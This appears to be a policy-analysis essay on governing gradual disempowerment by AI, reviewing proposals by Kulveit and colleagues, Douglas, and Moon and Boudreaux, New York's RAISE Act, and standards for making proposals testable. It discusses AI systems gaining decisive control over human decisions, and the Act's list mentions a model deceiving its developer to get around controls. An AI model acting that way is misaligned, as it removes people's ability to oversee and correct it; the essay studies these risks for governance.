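To limit AI's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively to support households and subsidise human work in key sectors. Legislatures could do all of this, so an actor would be easy to name. The proposals are weaker on whether the rules would work. The researchers expect such limits to sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and the more benefits are lost, the more companies gain by evading the limits. A company could satisfy an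 oversight rule by having one employee approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

Countries that adopt strict limits might also fall behind those that do not, until the strongest economies are the ones where people have the least influence. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps.

The tax would also make the state rely more on AI revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue gives it less reason to represent its citizens, and households that live on its payments would depend on it more. They call this shifting the burden, because the tax protects people's economic position by putting more weight on the political system. Household income could rise every year while citizens lost influence over the government, and the policy would still look successful if judged by income alone.

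The ideas for strengthening human influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, and conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI "delegates" that would represent a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. A delegate might help a tenant negotiate with a landlord who uses similar software. But tenants who let their delegates settle everything no longer make the decisions themselves, so delegates could weaken the human influence they are meant to strengthen.

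Kulveit and colleagues doubt that giving individuals more power is enough. They are unsure whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes.

The fourth remedy in "Gradual Disempowerment", aligning whole systems, is the least developed. The paper calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to maintain human values and agency in systems that combine people and machines. It acknowledges that no one yet has a compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence. A research council could fund this work today but could not say what result would count as success.

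### From remedies to research projects

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of that paper's two lead authors, published a list of research projects on gradual disempowerment. He expected that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received.

The projects on indicators and policy are the most relevant. Douglas asks which features of the world to track, how to measure and forecast them, and how to combine them into a representative set that allows for important things nobody can measure. He notes that the governments using the indicators might themselves have reasons to reduce human influence. He also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. For example, if a ministry had to keep AI's share of its decisions below a fifth, it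 could comply by splitting each decision made by a person into several small ones.

Douglas thinks red tape is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". It would work by causing delay, and a regulator could impose it. He doesn't propose a particular barrier or say what people should do with the extra time, because he regards finding useful and feasible barriers as part of the project. He called this the project he most wished he could do himself, and said he was making no effort to do it.

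Other projects would test whether governments become less responsive to their citizens when they rely less on taxing people's work. One is to study Norway, which earns a great deal from oil but has not become a "rentier state", a state that lives on such income and can ignore its citizens. Norway's example suggests that a government can stay responsive under these conditions, but the country was already a democracy when it found oil, so its experience may not help countries with weaker institutions.

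Another project is to study how aristocracies lost power, especially where there was little bloodshed, as in Britain. This history is relevant to a common reply to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that people could keep their influence by owning shares in a fast-growing AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that British landowners, who also started out rich, still lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. If Millidge is right, a government that tracked only household wealth could miss a loss of influence.

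Douglas also wants benchmarks that score how well an AI model works with a person. Developers compete for high scores, so a popular benchmark of this kind might push them towards AI that assists people. The proposal comes close to answering the three questions, since researchers could build the benchmark and competition would supply the mechanism. They could test success by comparing the pair with the AI working alone. If the AI does just as well alone, employers have little reason to keep the person, however high the pair scores.

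### A formal model of lost agency

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, offer a way to measure who has the power to decide. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

The model is about decisive coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice between two options if its members get the option they prefer whenever they all agree, even if everyone else prefers the other. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end this power.

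A nine-member planning committee that decides by majority vote is a simple example. Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. The table shows what would happen if the city gradually replaced members with AI systems that could vote.

| People on the committee | AI systems on the committee | Minimal decisive coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|
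| 9 | 0 | 126 |
| 8 | 1 | 56 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Each step gives only one of the nine seats to an AI system, but the first step removes more than half of the possible all-human majorities. When five people remain, they still hold most of the seats, but they can act without the AI systems only if all five agree. If the four AI systems are copies of one model and always vote together, they need only one person's vote to form a majority.

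Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can erode human agency. The table illustrates the first, which they call AI enfranchisement, where AI systems gain decision-making power. The second is human disenfranchisement, where fewer people take part. If the committee shrank from nine people to three, two could decide instead of five. The third is AI agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

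In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. Agenda control also makes the measures depend on the stage of the decision at which an analyst starts counting. If all nine committee members are human but an AI system chooses which of 200 planning applications they see, an analyst who looks only at the final vote will find no AI in any coalition. An analyst who also counts the shortlisting will find that every winning coalition includes the AI system, which can reject any application on its own.

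In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a society is to that state, but the condition does not specify who is in the coalition. Three generals who ruled a country by mutual agreement could meet it without any AI. So could a committee that acts only when all nine members agree, since its only minimal coalition is the whole committee. Officials would also have to look at the coalition's size and membership.

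The mathematics can describe a loss of agency precisely, but it cannot show that any real society is losing agency, or how fast. Boudreaux gives practical reasons for thinking the loss could become permanent: AI systems would have to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but testing them would require evidence about real institutions.

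### What organisations could measure now

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

- Researchers should evaluate how new AI systems affect human decision-making.
- Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.
- Organisations and governments should track the human share of decisive coalitions over time.
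- Organisations should test whether they could restore human decision-making.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, could include the make-up of coalitions among its measures of AI risk. NIST could do this, but its framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, so it could not require anyone to keep people in charge. Moon and Boudreaux do not set a minimum level of participation. They say it should depend on what each area needs for decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

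A city could already count the decisive coalitions on any committee with written voting rules. The same method would be very hard to apply to a stock market or a national culture, which have no membership list or formal vote.

Boudreaux suggests some simpler trends to watch: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A bank or a hospital could probably get all three from its own records. In June 2026, RAND was still developing its "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

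An override rate alone doesn't show how well officials catch errors. Officials who reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations have made no mistakes if those were the only wrong ones, but have caught at most a fifth of the errors if 100 were wrong. An auditor could distinguish these cases by planting recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch, cancelling any they miss before they take effect.

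Testing whether human decision-making could be restored is the most useful of the four recommendations, because an organisation can clearly fail the test. For example, a planning office might switch off its AI system for one week a year. If staff who normally handle 500 applications a week manage only 60 without it, the office could not quickly return to human decisions. It would then have to choose between training more people and accepting that it depends on the system.

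Moon and Boudreaux say that reversing course requires keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and places for people to deliberate. All of these cost money, and a company that neglects them can undercut one that keeps them. The same competitive pressure drives gradual disempowerment, so voluntary tests will probably be rarest where people most need them. A regulator could require the tests in hospitals or power companies, but would have to decide how much delay and error to accept.

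### How existing rules score

Governments would have less need for new proposals if their existing rules already dealt with structural risk. To check whether they do, an analyst in 2026 scored 21 prominent governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley declaration and AI companies' safety policies, against 29 categories of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if it also backed them with enforcement, such as audits or penalties.

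The average score over all 609 combinations was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight areas, economic and systemic risks had the lowest average, 0.30, followed by human and societal risks at 0.35. Alignment and control had the highest, but it was only 1.04. Just 2% of the scores by area reached 3, almost all of them for two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act, but only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, where Google DeepMind's policy scored zero. The analyst thinks governance focuses on the risks that institutions already have the tools to address. An AI company can test its own model for dangerous abilities, while a response to widespread job losses would need labour ministries, schools and welfare agencies to work together. Companies also have little reason to write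 binding rules about their own market power.

One analyst assigned these scores, published the excerpts and reasoning behind them, and invited corrections, but a second rater might have scored many of the texts differently. The scale does not measure how well a requirement is drafted, and a score of 3 means only that someone provided for enforcement, whether or not it works.

The average is also easy to misread. If one strong law covered a risk and the other 20 instruments ignored it, its average score would be only 0.14, even though people living under that law might be well protected. For a particular country, the best score among the rules that apply there would be more informative.

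A list of AI instruments also leaves out unemployment insurance, tax law and most competition law, which governments already use against economic harm. The low scores therefore support only the conclusion that rules written specifically for AI rarely deal with its economic and social effects. The scoring did not address whether older laws can deal with those effects.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is much more specific than the remedies proposed for gradual disempowerment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

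The New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

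The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the incident reports and can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required disclosure statement.

A law can name an office before that office is ready to work. The new office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will share the cost of administering the law, which should make it easier to hire more staff.

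It is easier to check whether a company has met a deadline than whether the Act makes anyone safer. From 2028 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act. The Act does not specify how to tell whether a lack of reports in 2027 means that there were no incidents or that companies failed to notice or disclose them.

Structural risk falls almost entirely outside the Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through "a single incident". A loss in the value of shares does not count as damage. The incidents that developers must report are:

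- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

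If New York's ten largest insurers let AI decide nearly every claim, dismissed the staff who used to do it, and persuaded the state to abolish the right to appeal to a person, New Yorkers would lose influence over decisions that can ruin them. But no AI developer would have an incident to report.

The office can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, consistent with the Act's purpose. It might be able to ask developers how much of their research they have handed over to AI, because large developers must already send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A question about jobs in insurance would be harder to justify.

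Legislators wrote the Act to deal with catastrophic incidents, so it is unfair to fault them for leaving out gradual change. But a government could pass many laws like this one, each with a named actor and a deadline, and still do nothing about structural risk, because a law reduces a harm only if its mechanism acts on that harm.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Actor | Mechanism | Success test | What is missing |
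|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure human influence** (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nobody named, though statistics offices could do some of it | Early warning gives people time to respond | None | A level that calls for action, and somebody to take it |
| **Limit AI influence** (Kulveit and colleagues) | Regulators and legislatures in general | Rules and taxes slow the replacement of people | None | A way to prevent evasion and bring in other countries |
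| **Strengthen human influence** (Kulveit and colleagues) | Mostly nobody named | Better institutions and tools help people keep up with AI | None | Evidence that the tools would not replace the people they serve |
| **Align whole systems** (Kulveit and colleagues) | Researchers in general | Not yet known | None | A description of the goal |
| **Indicators and red tape** (Douglas) | Researchers, and implicitly regulators | Barriers delay the loss of influence | None | A particular barrier, and a use for the time it buys |
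| **Minimum human participation** (Moon and Boudreaux) | Policymakers, with NIST as a possible source of measures | People keep enough power to decide | The human share of decisive coalitions | The minimum, and a rule for counting AI shortlists |
| **Tests of reversibility** (Moon and Boudreaux) | Organisations that use AI | People keep the skills to take decisions back | Whether they can restore human decision-making | A pass mark, and a reason to run the test |
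| **RAISE Act** (New York State Senate) | Developers, a state office and the attorney general | Disclosure and fines encourage companies to manage risks | Compliance with deadlines and published plans | A measure of safety, and any duty that covers gradual harm |

### Vagueness without the label

Neither Douglas nor Kulveit and colleagues base their remedies on the claim that gradual disempowerment is a wicked problem. Yet "ecosystem alignment" is at least as vague as Doker's recommendations for AGI, which do rest on the wicked-problem label. Gurumurthy and Chami used the label and still made definite proposals. The "Digital Gorilla" paper calls for polycentric governance but also specifies some powers.

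These texts are a small, non-random sample, so they cannot show how often the label and vagueness occur together. They do show that a writer can be vague without using the label, and can use it and still be specific.

Ignorance probably explains more of the vagueness in these proposals than the "wicked problem" label does. Nobody knows at what point people would permanently lose their influence, so nobody can yet set a well-founded limit. Responsibility is also scattered, and no ministry is in charge of how much influence citizens have overall. Writers who want to say who should act may find that no existing body has the authority their remedy requires.

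The "wicked problem" label may still affect how people treat a gap. Kulveit and colleagues present theirs as unfinished work, and Douglas turned some of it into tasks a student could start. In five years, readers can check whether anyone has found a tipping point or built a good set of indicators. If Doker's questions about AGI are still open then, the theory of wicked problems gives readers no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

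## Standards that would make structural proposals testable

Policy analysts already have methods for filling many of the gaps in proposals on structural AI risk. These methods suggest five requirements, which build on the questions about actor, mechanism and success test. Anyone who recommends a policy for a wicked problem should state:

- **The property:** which property of wickedness matters in this case, and what it changes in the advice.
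- **The actor:** who will carry out the policy, and what gives them the authority.
- **The causal steps:** how the actor's work should lead to less harm, and what each step takes for granted.
- **The indicator:** what somebody will measure, its level today, and the level that will count as failure on a stated date.
- **The response:** which result will end or change the policy, and who has to act on it.

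### Which problem, and in what way wicked

The advice depends on which property the problem has. Keeping trained staff, for example, would help if people could not easily regain lost influence, but it would not settle a dispute about what influence means. TNO's problem profiles also match methods to difficulties.

Peters objected to broad labels more than thirty years before he criticised "wicked problem". Linder and Peters (1984), in *From Social Theory to Policy Design*, argued against sorting problems under headings such as "health". Maintaining the quality of medical care and controlling its cost are both health problems, but they probably need different remedies. Linder and Peters also thought governments reused familiar remedies without asking whether they suited the new problem. When such a remedy failed, people blamed waste or bad management instead of the choice of remedy. Supporters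 of "adaptive governance" can explain away its failures in the same way.

A government can also work on the wrong problem. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, calls this a Type III error, by analogy with Type I errors (false alarms) and Type II errors (missed effects) in statistics. He retells a story about an office building where people complained of long waits for the lifts. Engineers proposed more lifts, faster lifts or computer control, but the rent could not justify the cost. A junior employee suggested putting mirrors in the lobbies, and the waits seemed shorter once people had something to look at.

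Dunn thought the real problem was boredom, which the engineers had missed. But mirrors do not shorten a wait, so if the tenants were losing working time, the engineers had the right problem. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by giving its chatbot a friendlier tone. Complaints might fall even though claimants had lost any real chance to challenge a decision. Deciding which problem is the right one depends partly on values, so officials should at least know the alternatives.

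Dunn has a procedure for finding them. The analyst contacts a few people with a stake in the issue, then the people who agree with them most and least, until no new names come up. The analyst collects each person's account of the problem and counts how many new ideas it adds. New ideas usually stop appearing after 15 to 25 people.

Dunn tried this on the American speed limit of 55 miles an hour, using reports by 38 state officials. The officials gave 718 explanations for changes in road deaths, but only 109 were distinct, and hardly any new ones appeared after the 22nd official. Some of the 109 concerned the economy, such as unemployment and the price of oil. In Dunn's statistical model, these economic factors explained changes in deaths better than the speed limit did, and he concluded that the limit had done relatively little to save lives.

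The procedure gives an analyst a rule for when to stop listing opinions, which is useful because Rittel and Webber thought work on a wicked problem had no natural stopping point. It cannot show that the list contains the right answer. If the sample includes only officials, they can run out of new ideas before anyone has asked a driver.

Dunn's conclusion about the speed limit is also doubtful. He reports that the limit explained about 15% of the variation in deaths, but that figure does not measure how many lives the limit saved. A limit that never changed would explain none of the variation, even if it saved many lives. Dunn himself says there is little research on whether methods like his work.

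### Causes, values and instruments

According to Linder and Peters, once officials have chosen a problem, they need to know what causes it, what values to judge the options by, and how the available instruments work. For example, a doctor who knows that germs cause a disease still has to decide whether a cure is worth its side effects and know which drug kills the germs.

Linder and Peters found that large social theories tend to be strong on one of three elements (causes, values and instruments) and weak on another. Macroeconomics explains causes in detail but does little to justify the values behind it. John Rawls's theory of justice is strong on values but has only a rudimentary account of instruments. By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment is strong on causes and weak on instruments, and more work on causes would not necessarily correct that.

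To assess an instrument, Linder and Peters adapted a checklist of ten questions. Four of them are especially useful for structural AI risk:

- Has the instrument worked in similar situations?
- Will it distort other social or economic processes?
- Is there enough information to operate it and monitor its effects?
- Do the people who will administer it believe it will work?

A tax on AI revenue scores poorly on the distortion question if it makes the state more dependent on AI companies. A rule requiring a person to approve every AI decision scores poorly on the belief question if the people approving think their approval is a formality.

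A rule from economics holds that a government normally needs as many policy instruments as it has targets, because an instrument that moves one target often disturbs another. "Human influence" covers at least the economy, the state and culture, so no single policy is likely to preserve it. A writer should say which part a policy is meant to preserve.

An analyst can give specific advice even when people disagree about values. Linder and Peters suggest making the advice conditional on the goal. For example, an analyst could tell a minister to automate every benefit decision if fast payment matters most, but to keep some caseworkers if being able to change course matters more. The minister then chooses and has to answer for the choice.

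### Choosing the actor

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that calling them all "AI legislation" hides how little they have in common. They advise lawmakers to specify the harm first and then choose whom to regulate. The candidates are chip makers, cloud computing companies, data suppliers, developers of AI models, organisations that deploy AI applications, the platforms that support these applications, and the people who use them.

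Because there are few chip makers and cloud companies, rules for them are easier to enforce, but such rules are blunt. A chip maker cannot know whether a benefits agency in another country has dismissed its caseworkers, but the agency does, so a rule about caseworkers should apply to the agency. The same choice follows from a principle that Curl and Rozenshtein borrow from negligence law, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They admit that people often disagree about who that is.

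They also consider when to act. Prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, while waiting lets a government learn what the harm is. But waiting leaves victims to seek compensation afterwards, and people who cannot afford a lawyer often will not get any. Many benefit claimants cannot afford one, which is a reason to regulate the agency in advance.

Curl and Rozenshtein test whether a rule is enforceable by asking whether anyone can see if the actor complies, who will enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter violations. The enforcer needs legal authority, expertise and a budget. They draw on crime research, which finds that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A government with a limited budget should therefore usually pay for inspections before it raises fines.

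This approach works less well for harms that nobody in particular causes. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that control over chips and computing power becomes more valuable when no single defendant is responsible. Such control may help against an anonymous attacker, but it is a poor remedy if thousands of employers each replace a few workers. A legislature can still divide the harm by institution and make each institution responsible for its part, although the parts may not add up to the whole harm.

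### Writing down the steps

Charities and aid agencies often write a "theory of change", an account of how an activity should lead step by step to a result, and of the assumptions behind each step. A charity that gives out mosquito nets to prevent malaria assumes that families will hang them up and that local mosquitoes bite at night. It can check both assumptions long before it can measure deaths from malaria.

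Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University did something similar for AI policy in *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025). They broke five American proposals down into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, and looked for the assumptions behind each one. They call a goal with no means of reaching it "merely an aspiration". Most of the proposals relied on a supply of people with AI skills, so a government could start training them before deciding which proposal to adopt. The proposals differed on which techniques reduce the risks.

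One of the five shows why assumptions about actors need checking too. In 2023 OpenAI made its Superalignment team responsible for part of managing the risks from advanced AI, and later disbanded the team. A reader who had listed "this team will continue to exist" as an assumption would have noticed when the plan lost one of its actors.

Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. Any test of progress needs that information.

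Sometimes the final result is too distant or disputed to measure. Weick (1984), in *Small Wins*, argued that people who think of social problems on a massive scale become too overwhelmed to innovate. He recommended pursuing a series of concrete, complete results of moderate importance, which would attract allies and deter opponents. Termeer and Dewulf turned this idea into a way of evaluating policy on wicked problems. Evaluators identify small wins and judge their value, examine whether anything is making them add up to larger change, and use what they learn to adjust policy so that it produces more small wins.

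An evaluator who looks only for wins will find some in almost any programme, even a failing one. The most important part of the method is therefore checking whether the wins accumulate, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Small wins for grand challenges*, by Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken, found that the processes by which local initiatives grow did reinforce one another, but were generally too weak to transform existing practices because policy gave them little support. The kind of win also matters, because a new technology does not necessarily change who makes the decisions. In a presentation on the shift to a circular economy, Termeer noted that most of the small wins were technological innovations.

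Small wins can serve as an indicator if the evaluator says in advance how far a win should spread by a certain date, and also counts the losses. A town's decision to keep a human appeals panel is a small win, but if 3 towns set up such panels in a year and 40 abolish theirs, people are still losing influence.

### A benefits agency that automates its decisions

"Adopt adaptive governance to preserve human influence" is an example of advice that needs to be made testable. Suppose a national benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a week. Its 400 caseworkers used to decide 25 each, but an AI system now decides most of the claims, and the agency plans to dismiss all the caseworkers. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

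| Requirement | "Adopt adaptive governance to preserve human influence" | A specific proposal for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Property** | Not stated | Trained staff are hard to replace, so the law has to come before the dismissals |
| **Actor** | Nobody named | The legislature passes the law, the agency keeps 120 caseworkers, and the national audit office tests them |
| **Causal steps** | None given | Caseworkers who keep deciding claims keep their skills, so the agency can stop using the AI system if it has to |
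| **Indicator** | None | In a week without AI, twice a year, caseworkers decide at least 2,500 urgent claims and get no more than 8% wrong, compared with 6% before automation |
| **Response** | None | After a failure, the social security ministry has 30 days to halt further automation and publish a plan |

The minimum of 120 caseworkers is based on the number of claims that cannot wait. If 2,500 people a week apply because they have no other income, 100 caseworkers can decide their claims at the old rate of 25 each per week. Another 20 cover holidays and illness. In ordinary weeks, each caseworker decides ten claims without AI to stay in practice and spends the rest of the time on appeals and on checking the system's work.

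During the drill, the AI system keeps handling the other 7,500 claims, so those claimants do not wait longer. It also processes the urgent claims, but the caseworkers cannot see its answers until they have made their own decisions. Where the two disagree, a senior caseworker reviews the claim before the agency pays or refuses it.

Auditors then recheck a random sample of 400 of the caseworkers' original decisions. If the caseworkers still get 6% of decisions wrong, they have about a 4% chance of failing the accuracy test through bad luck. If their true error rate has risen to 10%, they have about a 90% chance of failing. A stricter threshold would catch more real decline but cause more false alarms.

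The response needs to be specified in as much detail as the test. If the ministry does nothing within 30 days, further automation stops by law, and claimants' groups can ask a court to enforce the halt. After two failures in a row, the ministry has to return 1,000 claims a week to caseworkers, which means hiring 40 more. If the caseworkers pass four drills in a row with at least a day to spare, the ministry may reduce the minimum by ten posts. The policy can become stricter or looser, under conditions everyone knows beforehand.

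The 120 caseworkers cost £5.4 million a year at £45,000 each, or about £10 a claim. The legislature may think that too much to pay for being able to change course, but it would then be giving up that ability knowingly.

Passing the drill shows that the agency could go back to human decisions, but not that claimants or voters have any influence over the agency, so the proposal needs another indicator for that influence. Suppose that before automation the agency carried out 80% of tribunal rulings within 60 days. If the caseworkers pass every drill for four years but that share falls below 70%, keeping the caseworkers has not been enough to preserve outside influence, and the legislature should replace or extend the policy.

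The drill is also a small win that might spread. After four years, the legislature could review whether the tax office, the housing department or any other body had adopted something similar. If none had, the legislature would have to either require the drills more widely or accept that they protect only one agency.

### Gamed indicators and neglected problems

Critics of targets will expect the agency to cheat. It could hire temporary staff just before each drill, or classify fewer claims as urgent. The audit office can make this harder by choosing the week of the drill, giving three days' notice, and counting only people who have worked as caseworkers for the past six months. The law can define an urgent claim, and auditors can investigate any sudden fall in the number of urgent claims.

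These precautions cost money and will not prevent all cheating. An indicator can also mislead when everyone is honest. Linder and Peters point out that a national total can hide a serious need because it may combine many local trends that differ. The agency might pass overall even if its only caseworkers who speak a minority language have all left. Auditors should therefore publish results for each region and group of claimants as well as the total. The possibility of cheating is a reason to use several indicators and revise them, but with no indicators the agency could perform badly without having to hide it.

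The objection that measurable problems crowd out important ones is harder to answer. Head gave a similar warning about splitting wicked problems into small projects. A ministry that rewards testable proposals could end up with worthwhile drills in twenty agencies but no policy on the larger risk that elections will stop influencing the government.

The five requirements cannot prevent this, because they help a government judge one proposal at a time and do not rank problems by importance. It would help if every proposal briefly stated what it leaves out, as Churchman wanted from people who tame only part of a problem. A research funder could also help by reserving a fixed share of its budget, say a fifth, for important questions that nobody yet knows how to measure. Officials who get credit for meeting targets will still tend to prefer problems that have them.

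### Research that cannot name an actor yet

Researchers who are still working out whether a risk exists often cannot say who should deal with it. If they had to name an actor, they might stop publishing or pick one at random. To avoid this, writers could say whether they are offering a description, a hypothesis or a proposal, and readers could judge each by different standards.

| What the writer offers | Example | What readers should expect |
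|---|---|---|
| **Description** | Benefits agencies are dismissing caseworkers as they adopt AI | Definitions and evidence that other people can check |
| **Hypothesis** | Agencies without caseworkers become slower to obey tribunal rulings | Causal steps, and an observation that would count against them |
| **Proposal** | The legislature should require 120 caseworkers and a drill twice a year | All five requirements |

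Under this scheme, much of Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis, and it would be unfair to criticise that part for not naming a regulator. The paper also suggests that governments tax AI revenue. This is a proposal, though an early one, so readers can reasonably ask what the rate would be, what the tax is meant to achieve and what would show that it had failed.

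Writers could abuse the scheme by calling everything a hypothesis. A report might describe itself as exploratory and still advise governments in its conclusion to "embrace adaptive, polycentric governance". Readers can deal with this by treating any sentence that tells somebody what to do as a proposal, wherever it appears and whatever the writer calls it. The writer can then add the missing details or change the sentence to "we do not yet know what governments should do", which is often more honest.

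Descriptions can also influence policy without recommending anything. If a respected institute announces that human control of the economy is ending, a minister may rush out a bill before anyone has tested the claim. The staged approach does not prevent this, but it lets critics point out that the bill needs its own causal steps and test, which the institute's description does not provide.

The five requirements also need coding rules, so that two people who score the same policy document usually agree on whether it names an actor. Their agreement would not prove that specific proposals do more good than vague ones, which nobody seems to have tested.

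### Acting before a test exists

Some risks may be too large or too fast for a government to wait until it has a reliable indicator. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that prevention may be essential when harm spreads quickly, because a remedy could come too late. Small experiments are not a safe alternative if Dror's conditions do not hold, for instance because past experience is no longer a guide to the current problem.

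An emergency measure can still meet most of the requirements. Suppose the benefits agency wants to dismiss its last 120 caseworkers next month, and nobody has designed a drill yet. The legislature could forbid the dismissals for 18 months and tell the audit office to develop a drill in that time. The law would specify who must act, and anyone could check the payroll to see whether the agency had complied. Nobody would know yet whether keeping the caseworkers does any good, but the law would set a date for finding out.

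The legislature could also work out how likely the danger must be to justify the delay. Keeping 120 caseworkers for 18 months costs £8.1 million. If dismissing them and later rebuilding the service would cost £60 million, including the harm to people paid late, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of needing them back is above 13.5%. That chance may be hard to estimate, but people who disagree about the law would know that it is the number they disagree about.

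A temporary measure needs a rule for what happens on its final day. If the ban ends then, the agency can delay the drill and dismiss everyone afterward. If the ban continues until the legislature votes to end it, it could become permanent without evidence that it works. It is safer to keep the ban until the audit office has reported if the step it prevents is hard to reverse, such as dismissing the last trained staff. Emergency powers that a government could abuse, such as the power to seize a company's computers, are safer if they expire.

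### The same standards for centralised proposals

Proposals for one powerful authority should have to specify a mechanism and a test, just as proposals for polycentric governance should. A proposal for a single authority can look more specific because it names an institution, but that institution may lack the powers it needs, as a drugs tsar may have no power over drug policy. For example, "A national AI authority should keep people in control" specifies neither a mechanism nor a test.

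Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a government wants one authority to approve every AI system that public bodies use to decide individual cases. If the authority has 40 reviewers and receives 600 systems a year, each reviewer handles 15, with about three weeks for each. If a proper test takes six weeks, the authority will have to skip half the tests or build up a long queue. Its legal powers would not help, because the proposal's causal steps require more time than its reviewers have.

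The authority also needs somebody to check its work, since a mistake by the only reviewer affects every public body at once. Curl and Rozenshtein describe arguments for and against concentrating AI development in a few large companies. With many developers, one may catch a problem that another has missed, but competition can lead them to cut corners on safety. A few large companies are easier to monitor, but they may gain enough political influence to weaken their regulator. A supporter of a central authority should therefore say who can overrule it and how the public would find out if the companies had captured it.

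Auditors could test the authority by returning to a sample of approved systems after a year. Suppose 20% of systems wrongly refuse too many claims, and the government sets a target of 10% within three years. It could assign half of its public bodies at random to the central authority and let the others approve their own systems under the same rules. If only one group reached 10%, the government would have good reason to extend that group's arrangement to the other. If neither did, the number of approving bodies was probably not the main problem.
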